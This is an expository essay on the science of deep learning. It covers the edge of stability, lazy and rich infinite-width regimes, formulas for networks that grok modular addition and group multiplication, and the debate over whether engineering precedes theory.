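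Engineers can't practically avoid the edge by choosing a smaller learning rate. In VGG, a standard image network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when the edge didn't limit it. Gradient descent would have needed at least 16,622 steps to stay below the threshold throughout, but it finished in 329 steps at a learning rate of 0.16. The parabola calculation correctly predicted the threshold but not what happens when training reaches it. Many proofs that gradient descent converges also assume a sharpness below 2/η, so they don't cover training at the edge.

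### The averaged path

A toy example shows how training can continue at the edge of stability without diverging. Suppose the loss is ½yx² − cy, where x is the position across a valley, y is the position along it, and c is a positive constant. The curvature across the valley is y, so the valley narrows as y grows. The slope along the valley is ½x² − c. While x is close to zero, this slope is negative and gradient descent increases y, which is progressive sharpening. Once y passes 2/η, the swings across the valley grow. When x² exceeds 2c, the slope along the valley becomes positive, and gradient descent moves back towards the wide end, where the swings die down.

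Earlier work had found this mechanism in real networks when only one direction oscillates. Usually several directions oscillate at once, and the exact path becomes chaotic. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) calculates the average path instead of the exact one.

Suppose that the weights are a distance x from their average position w, in the sharpest direction u. Write ∇L for the slope of the loss L in all directions, and ∇S for the slope of the sharpness S. Expanding the slope of the loss one term further than textbooks usually do gives

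∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w)

The term xSu produces the swings. It averages to zero because x is negative as often as positive. The last term doesn't average to zero, because x² is never negative. The average position therefore follows

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

where σ² is the average of x². The oscillation acts as a penalty on sharpness. Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness at exactly 2/η, and it can be computed from the two slopes. In the toy valley it is 2c. Cohen and colleagues call the resulting path the central flow, and they extended it to any number of oscillating directions.

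In real training runs on several network designs, the central flow stayed close to the actual weights over thousands of steps, while the usual continuous approximation drifted away once the sharpness reached the edge of stability. The central flow also predicted the size of the oscillations and the smoothed loss curve. This strongly supports physics-style reasoning. The derivation is informal, but it has no constants to fit, and its predictions are accurate in networks that nobody simplified to make them solvable.

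The central flow becomes less accurate at large learning rates, and its errors build up more often with cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models. It also assumes progressive sharpening without explaining it. Theorists have proved that sharpening occurs in deep linear networks, but they have no quantitative explanation of it in realistic networks.

The largest gap is between full-batch gradient descent and ordinary practice. Engineers train language models on small random batches with Adam, an algorithm that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes the continuous-time theory for Adam as underdeveloped. Two groups have still looked for the edge of stability in language models. One group, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), studied models with up to 787 million weights in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically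 Occur at the Edge of Stability?* They approximated the loss locally with a parabola, corrected for directions that curve downwards, and tested whether a slightly higher learning rate would make training on the parabola diverge. In one run, training on the parabola was stable at the actual learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times that rate. Training was often at the edge, but not when the learning rate became small, as it does late in many runs, or when the batches were too small.

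Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, disagree about small batches. They varied the batch size as well as the learning rate for a model with 150 million weights, and conclude that small-batch training also takes place at an edge, but one set by the noise in the batches. The disagreement is partly over what counts as an edge. Either way, the formula 2/η needs a more complicated replacement. The largest language models also have over a thousand times as many weights as any model these groups tested.

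### Two limits of infinite width

Cohen and colleagues noticed that sharpening weakens as networks get wider. It does not happen at all in the version of the infinite-width limit that theorists solved first, because the scaling used in that version means the features inside the network hardly change.

Suppose a network's output is the sum of the signals from n hidden neurons, divided by √n. This division keeps the output at a moderate size when the starting weights are random, because positive and negative signals mostly cancel. During training, the neurons change in a coordinated way, so their changes add up. If each signal shifts by an amount d in the helpful direction, the output shifts by n × d/√n, or d√n. To move the output by 1, each signal has to shift by only 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 neurons and goes to zero as the width grows. A wide network can therefore fit its training data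 while every hidden neuron does almost exactly what it did at the start, which theorists call the lazy regime.

A network whose weights barely change during training is easy to solve. Its output is very nearly a straight-line function of the changes in its weights, so training it is a form of linear regression, which statisticians have understood for two centuries. The solution depends on one fixed quantity, the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. In the one-weight network, the kernel for two inputs is their product. It is 4 for the input 2 with itself and 10 for the inputs 2 and 5, so a step that raises the output for 2 by 3.2 raises the output for 5 by 8. Theorists can use the kernel to calculate the final network and accurately predict its error on new examples.

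The calculation is correct, but it describes a kind of network that engineers mostly don't want. A lazy network can't learn new features, so the theory often greatly overestimates how many examples a real network needs. The laziness came from the choice to divide by √n, though it was easy to mistake it for a property of very wide networks in general.

If the output is divided by n instead, shifting every neuron by d moves the output by only d, so each neuron has to change by about 1 to move the output by 1, however many neurons there are. The features therefore change even at infinite width, without the finite-width corrections Roberts used to restore some feature learning. Theorists call this the rich regime. Simon and colleagues compare the two regimes to pushing a metal bar, which springs back after a light push but changes its internal structure under a heavy one.

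The same contrast appears in small networks. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the directions of the smaller network's three neurons. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved.

Lazy theory describes part of a language model's training. Meterez and colleagues replaced their model with its straight-line approximation at various points in training and measured how long each approximation stayed accurate. One made a tenth of the way through held for at most 0.3% of the total training, while one made nine-tenths of the way through held until the end. The features seem to form early, and by the end the model is close to lazy. Lazy theory therefore doesn't cover the period when the model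 learns most of what makes it useful.

The rich regime is harder to solve, but it has been more useful, notably for transferring learning rates from small networks to large ones. Simon and colleagues suspect that practical networks are best understood as approximations to infinite ones, much as a weather forecast computed on a grid approximates continuous air. They say this idea would be wrong if finite size had a general benefit, other than reducing computation, that engineers could not get in any other way.

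### The objection that decades of work produced no theory

Simon and colleagues think a theory of learning is possible, even though physicists and statisticians have worked on learning for decades without finding one. They argue that the networks worth explaining are recent, and that some regularities, such as the similar representations in different large models, only became visible in the last few years. Researchers can now test ideas quickly against experiments, and many more people have joined the field. Simon and colleagues add that most major sciences took several decades to develop.

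The reply is reasonable but limited. The 1985 capacity calculation succeeded for Hopfield's network, and it could hardly have explained transformers, which did not yet exist. The edge of stability is also a fair example of the change they describe, since researchers measured it in 2021 and had a quantitative account of it within a few years. But more people and better experiments don't guarantee that there is a simple theory to find. Jamie Simon himself told Imbue that he had watched the field "hit walls" for five to seven years before he saw results start to come together.

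The group lists ten open problems that it expects a mechanics of learning to solve within a decade, including explaining progressive sharpening and deriving the exponents of scaling laws. The list makes the group's optimism easier to check. Failure to solve most of them would be much better evidence against the programme than the slow progress of the past.

### The objection that the theory would leave out the algorithm

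In *Quick Paper Review*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, the reviewer finds it fairly plausible that there will be some theory, but sees "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network" with it, let alone to audit one. A company that wants to know whether its model is deceiving users needs to know what that model computes, which can't be learned from the average behaviour of networks during training.

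Simon and colleagues largely agree. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology. They also accept that their theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. In the interview, Simon said that quantum physics alone could hardly explain thought, but that without atomic physics nobody could explain why neurons fire. The comparison is a good defence of basic research, but it also supports the reviewer, because people don't use atomic physics to work out what someone is planning.

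For a deep linear network, such a theory can predict from the patterns in the data what the trained network will compute and the order in which it will learn those patterns. It doesn't determine which hidden neurons carry which pattern, since that depends on the starting weights. This matters little in a network this simple, but in a language model, the way the layers divide up the computation is the algorithm, which an auditor would want to know.

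The central flow does predict individual weights, but this doesn't help with an audit either. Researchers can already read every weight of a trained network, and calculating the flow takes more compute than training the network. Even if the prediction were perfect, an auditor would still have to interpret the weights.

A theory of training could still help indirectly. Interpretability researchers assume, for example, that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its neurons' outputs, and that only a few features are active at a time. Simon and colleagues hope to work out when such assumptions hold, but they list the definition of a feature among their open problems.

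A commenter on the review argued that if sophisticated theories of training explain so little about the largest models, the missing complexity may lie in the data, and theorists should study that instead. The reviewer replied that there is no guarantee of finding an adequate explanation in either training or the data. Simon and colleagues think a theory of data is needed as well. The deep linear network supports their view, since its equations can't be used until someone supplies the strengths of the patterns in the data.

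The objection about scope is right about auditing, and it is a fair criticism of the group's title, which describes a theory of deep learning as a whole. But a theory of training could be correct and useful even if the algorithm inside any given model remained unknown. Theorists have also begun to derive the structure of the learned algorithm from the mathematics of training, at least for small networks trained on modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of a clock face.

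## The view that trained networks contain exact mathematical structure

On a clock with seven hours, six hours after three o'clock is two o'clock, so 3 + 6 = 2 in arithmetic modulo 7. Although a line of code can do this kind of addition perfectly, researchers have trained thousands of small neural networks to learn it from examples, and some say they can write a formula for what the trained networks do. If they are right, physics-style reasoning has completely explained a trained network, at least in one simple case.

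A closed form in a network can be a formula for the function the network computes, for its trained weights, or for how training produces those weights. The one-weight network that learned to multiply by three has all of these formulas.

| The formula describes | In the one-weight network | In networks trained on modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| The function | Output = 3 × input | A sum of cosines for each possible answer |
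| The trained weights | w = 3 | Cosines with matching phases |
| The course of training | w = 3 − 2(1 − 8η)ᵗ | Frequencies learned one at a time, in simplified networks |

In a larger network, many different sets of weights compute the same function, so a formula for the function doesn't determine the weights. Even a formula for the weights doesn't explain why training produced them.

### Grokking on a clock face

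In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues were the first to report grokking, which they found in small networks trained on tasks like this one. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied the effect with addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible input pairs. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the others. It soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 training steps, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

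The cause of the delay is still debated. The transformer did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization (any technique that discourages overfitting). But Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, obtained grokking in a simpler network with plain gradient descent and no regularization. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules. The delay therefore depends on the training setup and is not specific to arithmetic. Physicists have proposed theories of it, for example in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023). Modular addition matters here mainly for what the network has learned by the end of training.

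### An algorithm made of waves

Nanda and colleagues found that their transformer adds numbers modulo p by rotating points around a circle. It first places each input number n on the circle at an angle of 2πkn/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency, and represents that position by the angle's cosine and sine. With p = 7 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are a seventh of a turn apart, so 3 is at 154 degrees and 6 is at 309 degrees.

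The network then adds the angles. It cannot do this directly, because it holds only their cosines and sines, but school trigonometry provides a way:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

In the example, the two angles add up to 463 degrees, which is 103 degrees after a full turn. This is where the number 2 is on the circle. Finally, the network compares the result with every possible answer c. At each frequency, the score for c is

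cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other c. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, with equal weight on each frequency, the total scores are as follows.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
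| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A single frequency gives the right answer, but the wrong answers 1 and 3 are close behind, with scores of 0.62. Different wrong answers come close at the other frequencies, so their scores cancel out in the total, while the right answer gains 1 from each frequency. Using several frequencies matters more when the modulus is large. With p = 113 and only frequency 1, the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998, and a little noise in the network could put it ahead.

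### Removing frequencies

With p = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies. The transformer used five of them in its later layers: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It produces about 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of two inputs and a possible answer. A weighted sum of five cosine terms explained 95% of the variance in these scores.

Nanda and colleagues then changed the network to see whether it depended on these waves. Removing any of the five key frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, which suggests that most of the rest was noise. They also removed the ten directions through which the last hidden layer affects the answer (a cosine and a sine for each key frequency), and the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, worse than random guessing.

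They used the same tests to look back at training. At each stage they measured how well the network did with only the five key frequencies (the restricted loss) and how well it did on its training data without them (the excluded loss). For the first 1,400 steps the network memorized, and the key frequencies played no part. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400 the excluded loss rose, so the network was relying more and more on the key frequencies, even for examples it had memorized. Its accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed during this period. It jumped only after step 9,400, while weight decay was removing what remained of the memorized solution.

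The jump is therefore the visible end of a gradual process, which accuracy alone would not have shown. But nobody could compute these two measures during the run, because they depend on which frequencies the finished network will use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes grokking as the most complete demonstration of such measures but notes that researchers typically derive them from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they could not predict when the jump would come.

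### Gromov's weights

The sum of cosines is a formula for the scores, and there is supporting evidence about the layers that produce them. Gromov, a physicist, went further and wrote down weights that solve the problem. His network has one hidden layer, where each neuron adds its two weighted inputs and squares the result.

Give a hidden neuron the frequency k. Its weight for the first input a is cos x, where x = 2πka/p + α, and its weight for the second input b is cos y, where y = 2πkb/p + β. Its output weight for the answer c is cos(2πkc/p + γ). The phases α, β and γ shift the waves sideways. Squaring the sum of the input weights gives

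(cos x + cos y)² = cos²x + cos²y + cos(x + y) + cos(x − y)

The term cos(x + y) contains a + b, which is what the network needs. Multiplying it by the output weight produces two waves, one of which is

½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p + α + β − γ)

If γ = α + β, the phases drop out and leave the cosine score from the table, so all neurons with this property reinforce one another. Every other term still contains phases, and these terms cancel when the phases are random and the network has many neurons. The formula is approximate for a finite network, but adding neurons can make the error as small as desired.

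When Gromov trained such networks from random weights, they arrived at nearly the same solution. Their weights became periodic, and α + β − γ clustered sharply around zero. Trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needs, because training adjusts the phases to cancel better than random ones do. He measured how closely the weights matched the formula with the inverse participation ratio, which physicists use to tell whether a wave is concentrated in a few places or spread out. The trained weights came close to the ideal value but did not reach it, so the network is a noisy approximation of the exact formula.

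The solution extends to some other problems, such as a² + b², where a² and b² replace a and b inside the cosines. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives explicit weights for sums of many terms and reports that networks trained to add four numbers modulo 11 learn qualitatively similar weights. Gromov had no formula for multiplication, although his network could learn it. One may still exist, because multiplication can sometimes be turned into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every nonzero number is a power of 3, so multiplying two of them amounts to adding their exponents modulo 6. The network failed on some other functions. Its accuracy on unseen pairs never rose above 1% for a³ + ab² + b, and Gromov could not say in advance which functions a network would learn.

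### Why training selects single frequencies

Other weights would fit all the training data just as well without being periodic. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) constructs an example and explains why training doesn't produce such weights. The argument uses the margin, which is the smallest gap on any input between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. Earlier theorists had shown that with a very weak penalty on large weights, the best solution is the one with the largest margin for a given overall size of the weights.

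For networks of Gromov's type, Morwani and colleagues proved that every neuron uses a single frequency in any solution with the largest margin. The key step is that a neuron's contribution depends on a product of three amplitudes at each frequency, two from its input weights and one from its output weights, while the penalty limits the sum of their squares. Suppose a neuron puts everything into one frequency and contributes 1. If it splits the squares equally between two frequencies, each amplitude shrinks by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2√2, so the two products together contribute about 0.71.

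They also proved that the network as a whole must use every frequency. The example with p = 7 shows why. A network that puts all its weight on frequency 1 has a margin of 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. If it instead divides the same total weight equally among neurons at frequencies 1, 2 and 3, the scores are a third of those in the bottom row of the table, and the margin rises to 3.5/3, or 1.17.

The networks trained by Morwani and colleagues did use every frequency. The transformer in the earlier experiment used only 5 of 56, so the theorem accounts for the waves but not for their small number. The theorem assumes squaring neurons, an unusual penalty and training on every possible pair, none of which held for the transformer. With a more common type of neuron and ordinary weight decay, they found that neurons were nearly but not completely specialized to one frequency.

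A theorem about the best solution also doesn't explain how training reaches it. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) derives how training proceeds in a two-layer network that starts with very small weights. At first no neuron has much effect on the output. Each slowly turns towards the pattern that would best reduce the remaining error, until one suddenly grows and the loss drops. The error that is left then determines which pattern the network learns next. The same framework reproduces how deep linear networks learn strong patterns before weak ones.

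In modular addition the patterns are frequencies. Each frequency pulls on a neuron in proportion to the cube of its strength in the input encoding, so a frequency twice as strong pulls eight times as hard. Kunin and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 20, using an encoding with three frequencies of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. By their formula, the loss should start at 6.56 and fall in steps to 1.56, 0.31 and 0. The network learned the frequencies in the predicted order, and a numerical solution of their equations closely matched the training.

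In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) extended the derivation to longer sequences and to operations other than addition. They found that the number of neurons a two-layer network needs grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. For p = 7, their construction uses 18 neurons to add two numbers and 16,896 to add ten. A recurrent network, which reads one number at a time, can do the task with a fixed number of neurons. They proved that suitable weights exist for the recurrent network, but have only partial experimental evidence that training finds them.

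These derivations explain less about the original experiment than they seem to. The usual encoding represents each number by setting its own input to 1 and all the others to 0. This encoding contains every frequency in equal strength, so the theory cannot rank the frequencies, and chance differences in the starting weights presumably determine which ones a network learns. Kunin and colleagues also trained on all possible pairs, which left no unseen pairs on which grokking could appear.

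*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) raises a different objection: showing that waves can represent modular addition doesn't show that training must discover them, and a previous analysis presupposed waves by first breaking the weights into frequencies. The second point is partly unfair, because any list of weights can be written as a sum of waves, and showing that all but one of the waves disappear takes a proof. But the theorists did know what to look for, since Nanda and colleagues had already found it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* tries to start from the statistics of the training data instead.

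Two papers from 2026 continue the work on this small problem. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* follows two-layer networks from the start of training to the finished model, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* presents its results as a concrete example of learning mechanics. For this family of simplified networks, theorists now have formulas for the function a network learns, its weights and much of its training.

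### The clock and the pizza

A small change to the network can produce a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which determines how much a transformer takes from each part of its input. The other had its attention fixed at a constant. Both networks placed the numbers on circles and added perfectly, but only the first used the algorithm described above, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock.

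The clock method has to multiply cosines and sines, which attention makes easy. The second network, which had no attention, averaged the two points, giving a point inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the line the average is on. These lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name pizza. Instead of products, the pizza method needs absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute easily.

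The pizza has a weakness. When two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their average is close to the centre, where all the lines meet. Its score for an answer c is therefore the clock's score multiplied by an extra factor:

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

With p = 7 again, the sums 1 + 1, 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 all equal 2. At frequency 1, the clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in each case, while the pizza gives it 1, 0.90 and 0.22. The pizza's score for 3 + 6 is 0.90 at frequency 2, so a second circle can compensate for a low score on the first. In the network Zhong and colleagues studied, one circle alone gave 33% accuracy and three gave 91%.

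Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between the two extremes and found a fairly sharp boundary between clocks and pizzas, which shifted with the width of the network. Some networks seemed to combine both algorithms, and many used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% among those with two to four layers. The others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers could not fully explain. Their criterion for a circle was strict, so these shares may exclude some imperfect circles. Even so, the well-understood formulas don't cover every network that can add.

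If the view is that a task has one natural formula which any network will find, this weakens it considerably. It weakens the claim that a given network has a formula less, since the pizza is as explicit a formula as the clock. The two use the same waves and differ only in how they combine them.

### Two accounts of shuffling cards

The dispute over group multiplication is more awkward because two teams studied networks of the same design and described different algorithms. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. Two shuffles in a row are always equivalent to a single shuffle, which the network has to identify. Unlike in addition, the result can depend on the order.

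Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalized the clock algorithm to any finite group. They used representations, which assign a matrix to every operation so that combining two operations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For a clock face, the matrices are rotations. In their proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for the two inputs a and b, multiplies them, and then multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each possible answer c. The score for c is the sum along the diagonal of the final matrix. If c is correct, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible sum.

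Their main network used two representations of the five-card shuffles. The sign representation records only whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the standard representation uses four-by-four matrices. Together they explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and keeping only the part they explained cut the loss by 70%.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the set-up and found no need for matrix multiplication. In its account, most neurons check simple facts about the combined shuffle, such as whether it moves the card in position 1 to position 5. The first shuffle moves that card to some position i, and the second moves the card in some position j to position 5. The combined shuffle passes the check only if i and j are the same. The neuron can test this by assigning the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five values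 of i, assigning the same numbers with opposite signs to the five values of j, and adding the two 
results. The sum is zero exactly when i = j. Telling zero from a negative number requires a second neuron with all signs reversed. The answers to 25 such checks identify the shuffle completely. The sets of shuffles that the neurons pick out are called cosets.

Much of the evidence for matrix multiplication would look the same under either account. A quantity that depends only on where a shuffle sends one card can always be built from the standard representation and a constant. If the network works by checking positions, its weights will therefore lie in the standard representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. Similarly, the sign representation is the distinction between even and odd shuffles, and Stander and colleagues found neurons devoted to it in every model. The two accounts still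 disagree about the middle step, where the network combines its inputs, which is also where the clock and the pizza differ.

Stander and colleagues drew a pessimistic lesson from the episode. They found it "incredibly difficult" to be confident about their conclusions, even though group multiplication is about as simple and well understood as a task can be.

Chughtai and colleagues also tested whether networks trained on the same task learn the same things, and found that the choice of representations and the order in which networks learned them varied with the random starting weights. They concluded that universality holds only in a weak form, in which networks share a family of solutions but the details are arbitrary. Marchetti and colleagues later derived an order for their simplified networks, in which representations with small matrices come first. The pull towards the sign representation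 is sixteen times as strong as the pull towards the standard one for five shuffles, but only twice as strong for two. This may explain why the experiments with two shuffles revealed no consistent order.

### Testing whether a formula is the network's own

All networks that add correctly give the same answers, so a formula that also gives those answers is no evidence of how a network works. The scores contain more information, but a formula that fits them well can still mislead. In the pizza network, the clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the scores, while the pizza formula explained 99%. A researcher who knew only the clock formula might have accepted it and attributed the remaining variance to noise. No fixed percentage would prove a formula right, because even when it explains 84.8% or 95% of the variance, an untried formula might fit better.

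Removing parts of a network is a stronger test, because it shows that the network depends on them. But clocks and pizzas depend on the same frequencies, so removing those frequencies would ruin either one. A stricter test replaces the parts with what the formula predicts. Nanda and colleagues replaced the outputs of 433 of their transformer's 512 neurons with simple expressions in sines and cosines, and the loss rose by only 3%. This supports their account of the individual neurons as well as the final scores.

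A measurement on which the candidates disagree is better still. Zhong and colleagues checked whether the score of the right answer changes with a − b, which differs between 4 + 5 and 3 + 6. They also compared how the scores respond to small changes in the position of each input. A pizza only uses the average of the two points, so it responds equally to both, while a clock generally does not. The similarity of the two responses was 99% in the network without attention and 33% in the other. This kind of test requires at least two explicit hypotheses, so discovering the pizza also improved the evidence for the clock.

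The most demanding test is to turn the explanation into a proof about the network's accuracy. For addition modulo 7 with three equal frequencies, the formula gives the right answer a score of 3 and every other answer a score of −0.5. If someone can prove that every score in the network differs from the formula's by less than 1.75, then the right answer always scores above 1.25 and every wrong answer scores below it, so the network never makes a mistake. A high average fit is not enough for a proof, because a formula can explain 95% of the variance and still be badly wrong about a few inputs.

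Such a proof is useful mainly as a test of the explanation, since checking all 49 sums is a quicker way to confirm the network's answers. It tests the explanation only if it derives its error limits from the weights of each layer instead of just comparing the final scores. If the network doesn't carry out one of the supposed steps, the possible error at that step will usually be too large for the proof to work. The proof can also fail when the explanation is correct, because small uncertainties add up from layer to layer, so success is much more informative than failure.

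## The view that engineering comes first

Engineers built image classifiers and chatbots without a formula for what happens inside a network. Simon and colleagues, who expect a theory, admit that it still "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning" and that researchers found most training methods by trial and error. Engineering pragmatists conclude that testing what works is enough, or better than theory. In the mild version of this view, theory comes after the working machines, and in the stronger version it is never worth the effort.

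### Rahimi and LeCun on alchemy

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of Berkeley won an award at NIPS, the conference now called NeurIPS, for a ten-year-old paper. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said machine learning had turned into alchemy. He complained that researchers didn't know why some algorithms worked and others failed, and that they had no rigorous way to choose between network designs. The audience applauded for 40 seconds, according to *AI researchers allege that machine learning is alchemy* (2018). François Chollet, also at Google, said people in the field relied on "folklore and magic spells", as *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (2018) reports.

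One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. It works extremely well, but he and Recht said they didn't understand it. He also described training runs that ended in very different places when the computer added the same numbers in a different order. Another example was a failed run that a colleague traced to a change in rounding, which had turned a setting of the Adam algorithm from 0.999 into 1 and caused divisions by zero. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht conceded that this was an ordinary software bug.

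Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, thought the comparison with alchemy was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argues that inventing new methods, including tricks, matters as much as understanding them, and that useful devices have "almost always" preceded their theories. His examples are the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. He thinks this is because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance.

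LeCun also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. Neural networks came with no guarantee that training would converge, so researchers abandoned them for more than ten years in favour of methods with proofs, even though networks already worked well in many situations. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. This is his best argument, because it describes a case where a demand for theory did harm. Later measurements support him, since networks often train at the edge of stability, where many convergence proofs don't apply, and still reach a low loss.

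Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi writes that "Math for math's sake won't help" and that the real problem is teaching, because newcomers see whole models that work like magic and experts rarely pass on their intuitions as simple experiments and theorems. In the addendum, he and Recht asked for better experiments more than for mathematical theories, and took the experimental physicist as their model. LeCun, who now belongs to the Simons collaboration on the physics of learning, told Rahimi to work on the theory of deep learning. He never said that theory was useless, so his argument supports the mild version of the engineering view.

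### What theory added to steam engines and aeroplanes

Simon and colleagues use steam and flight to support their own case. They point out that thermodynamics went on to explain much more than engines, and that aerodynamics led to better aircraft and a deeper understanding of how birds fly.

Thomas Newcomen built his first steam engine in 1712, James Watt patented a much better one in 1769, and Sadi Carnot published the first theory of heat engines in 1824. By then, builders had made engines several times more efficient without such a theory. Carnot argued that even a perfect engine can turn only part of its heat into work, and that the limit depends only on the two temperatures the engine runs between. In modern notation the limit is 1 − T₁/T₂, where T₁ is the colder temperature and T₂ the hotter, both measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 30 °C, the limit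 is 1 − 303/373, or about 19%. Raising the steam to 550 °C raises the limit to about 63%.

A builder could not have learned from trial and error alone whether an engine stuck at 15% efficiency needed better workmanship or hotter steam. Like Carnot's limit, Gardner's capacity limit rules out improvements that nobody has tried yet. Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's theory in the 1890s. His first design was unworkable and took years of trials to fix, but his 1897 engine turned about 26% of its fuel's energy into work, well above any steam engine of the day.

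The Wright brothers flew in 1903, before anyone had a good theory of wings, but they did have a formula for lift. When their gliders produced less lift than it predicted, they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 model wings in it. This is the sort of experiment that Rahimi and Recht wanted. In 1918, Ludwig Prandtl published a wing theory showing that one part of the drag, for a given speed and lift, is inversely proportional to the square of the wingspan. In 1935, Adolf Busemann calculated that swept-back wings would reduce drag at supersonic speeds, more than a decade before any pilot flew that fast. Airliners today use swept-back wings to fly just below the speed of sound.

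LeCun is therefore right about the order of events in both cases, and Simon and colleagues are right that engineers later learned things from theory that they could hardly have found by trial. Neither example supports the view that theory is unnecessary. But both are technologies whose theories succeeded, so they can't show that every technology eventually gets one. The wait for a theory also varied a lot, from 15 years between the Wrights and Prandtl to 112 between Newcomen and Carnot.

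LeCun's "almost always" is too strong, too. Radio came before information theory, but James Clerk Maxwell's equations predicted radio waves before Heinrich Hertz produced any. Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer mathematically in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. Cryptography resembled alchemy before Claude Shannon's work and the Diffie-Hellman method for agreeing on a secret key in public, according to the blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), by a teacher of the subject. Diffie-Hellman began as a mathematical idea, and centuries of practical code-making had not produced anything like it.

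### Language, data and elegant formulas

A stronger argument for the engineering view is that networks deal with material that has no simple theory. Three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, make this argument in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), a reply to the physicist Eugene Wigner's famous essay on why mathematics works so well in physics. They observe that formulas as short as f = ma explain much of physics, while an incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages. Language may never have an elegant theory, so they advise researchers to stop acting as if they were going to write one and to collect data instead.

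They had good evidence at the time. The best translation programs consisted mostly of huge tables of memorized phrases and used general rules only where these helped, for example with dates and numbers. Simple models with a lot of data regularly beat elaborate models with less. James Hays and Alexei Efros had written a program that removed an unwanted car or person from a photograph and filled the gap with a piece of another picture. The results were poor when the program had thousands of pictures to choose from, but quite good when it had millions.

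Memorization has limits, though, because a table can't help with a sequence it has never recorded. Google had published counts of all the sequences of up to five words in a trillion words of web text. A vocabulary of only 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word sequences, and a trillion words can contain at most one in every hundred million of them. The tables were still useful because people write only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Neural networks have since replaced the phrase tables, using abstract internal representations that Halevy and colleagues had warned were hard to learn or check and tended to lose information. Their general advice about data has held up much better than their preference for words over abstractions.

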